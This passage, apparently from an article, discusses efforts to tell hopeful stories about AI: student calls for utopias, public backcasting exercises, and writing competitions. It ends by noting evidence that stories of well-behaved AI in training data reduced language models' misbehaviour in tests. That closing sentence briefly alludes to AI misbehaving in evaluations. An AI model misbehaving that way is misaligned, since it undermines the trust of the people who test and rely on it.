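Some people want to change the stories told about AI. One of the Budapest students asked for positive utopias, saying that without them people would keep adapting to technology instead of developing it for a future they wanted. Vicsek and Pinter recommend exercises in which members of the public agree on a desirable future and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. The Future of Life Institute has sponsored competitions in which writers imagine societies that use AI well.

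Good futures are harder to turn into drama. Several students said films need conflict to attract an audience, and the winning script in one of those competitions is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally until there is a murder. It is also unclear how much hopeful stories would change public opinion, since there is little evidence that frightening ones did. There is better evidence that they affect AI itself. Adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training data has made language models misbehave less in tests.
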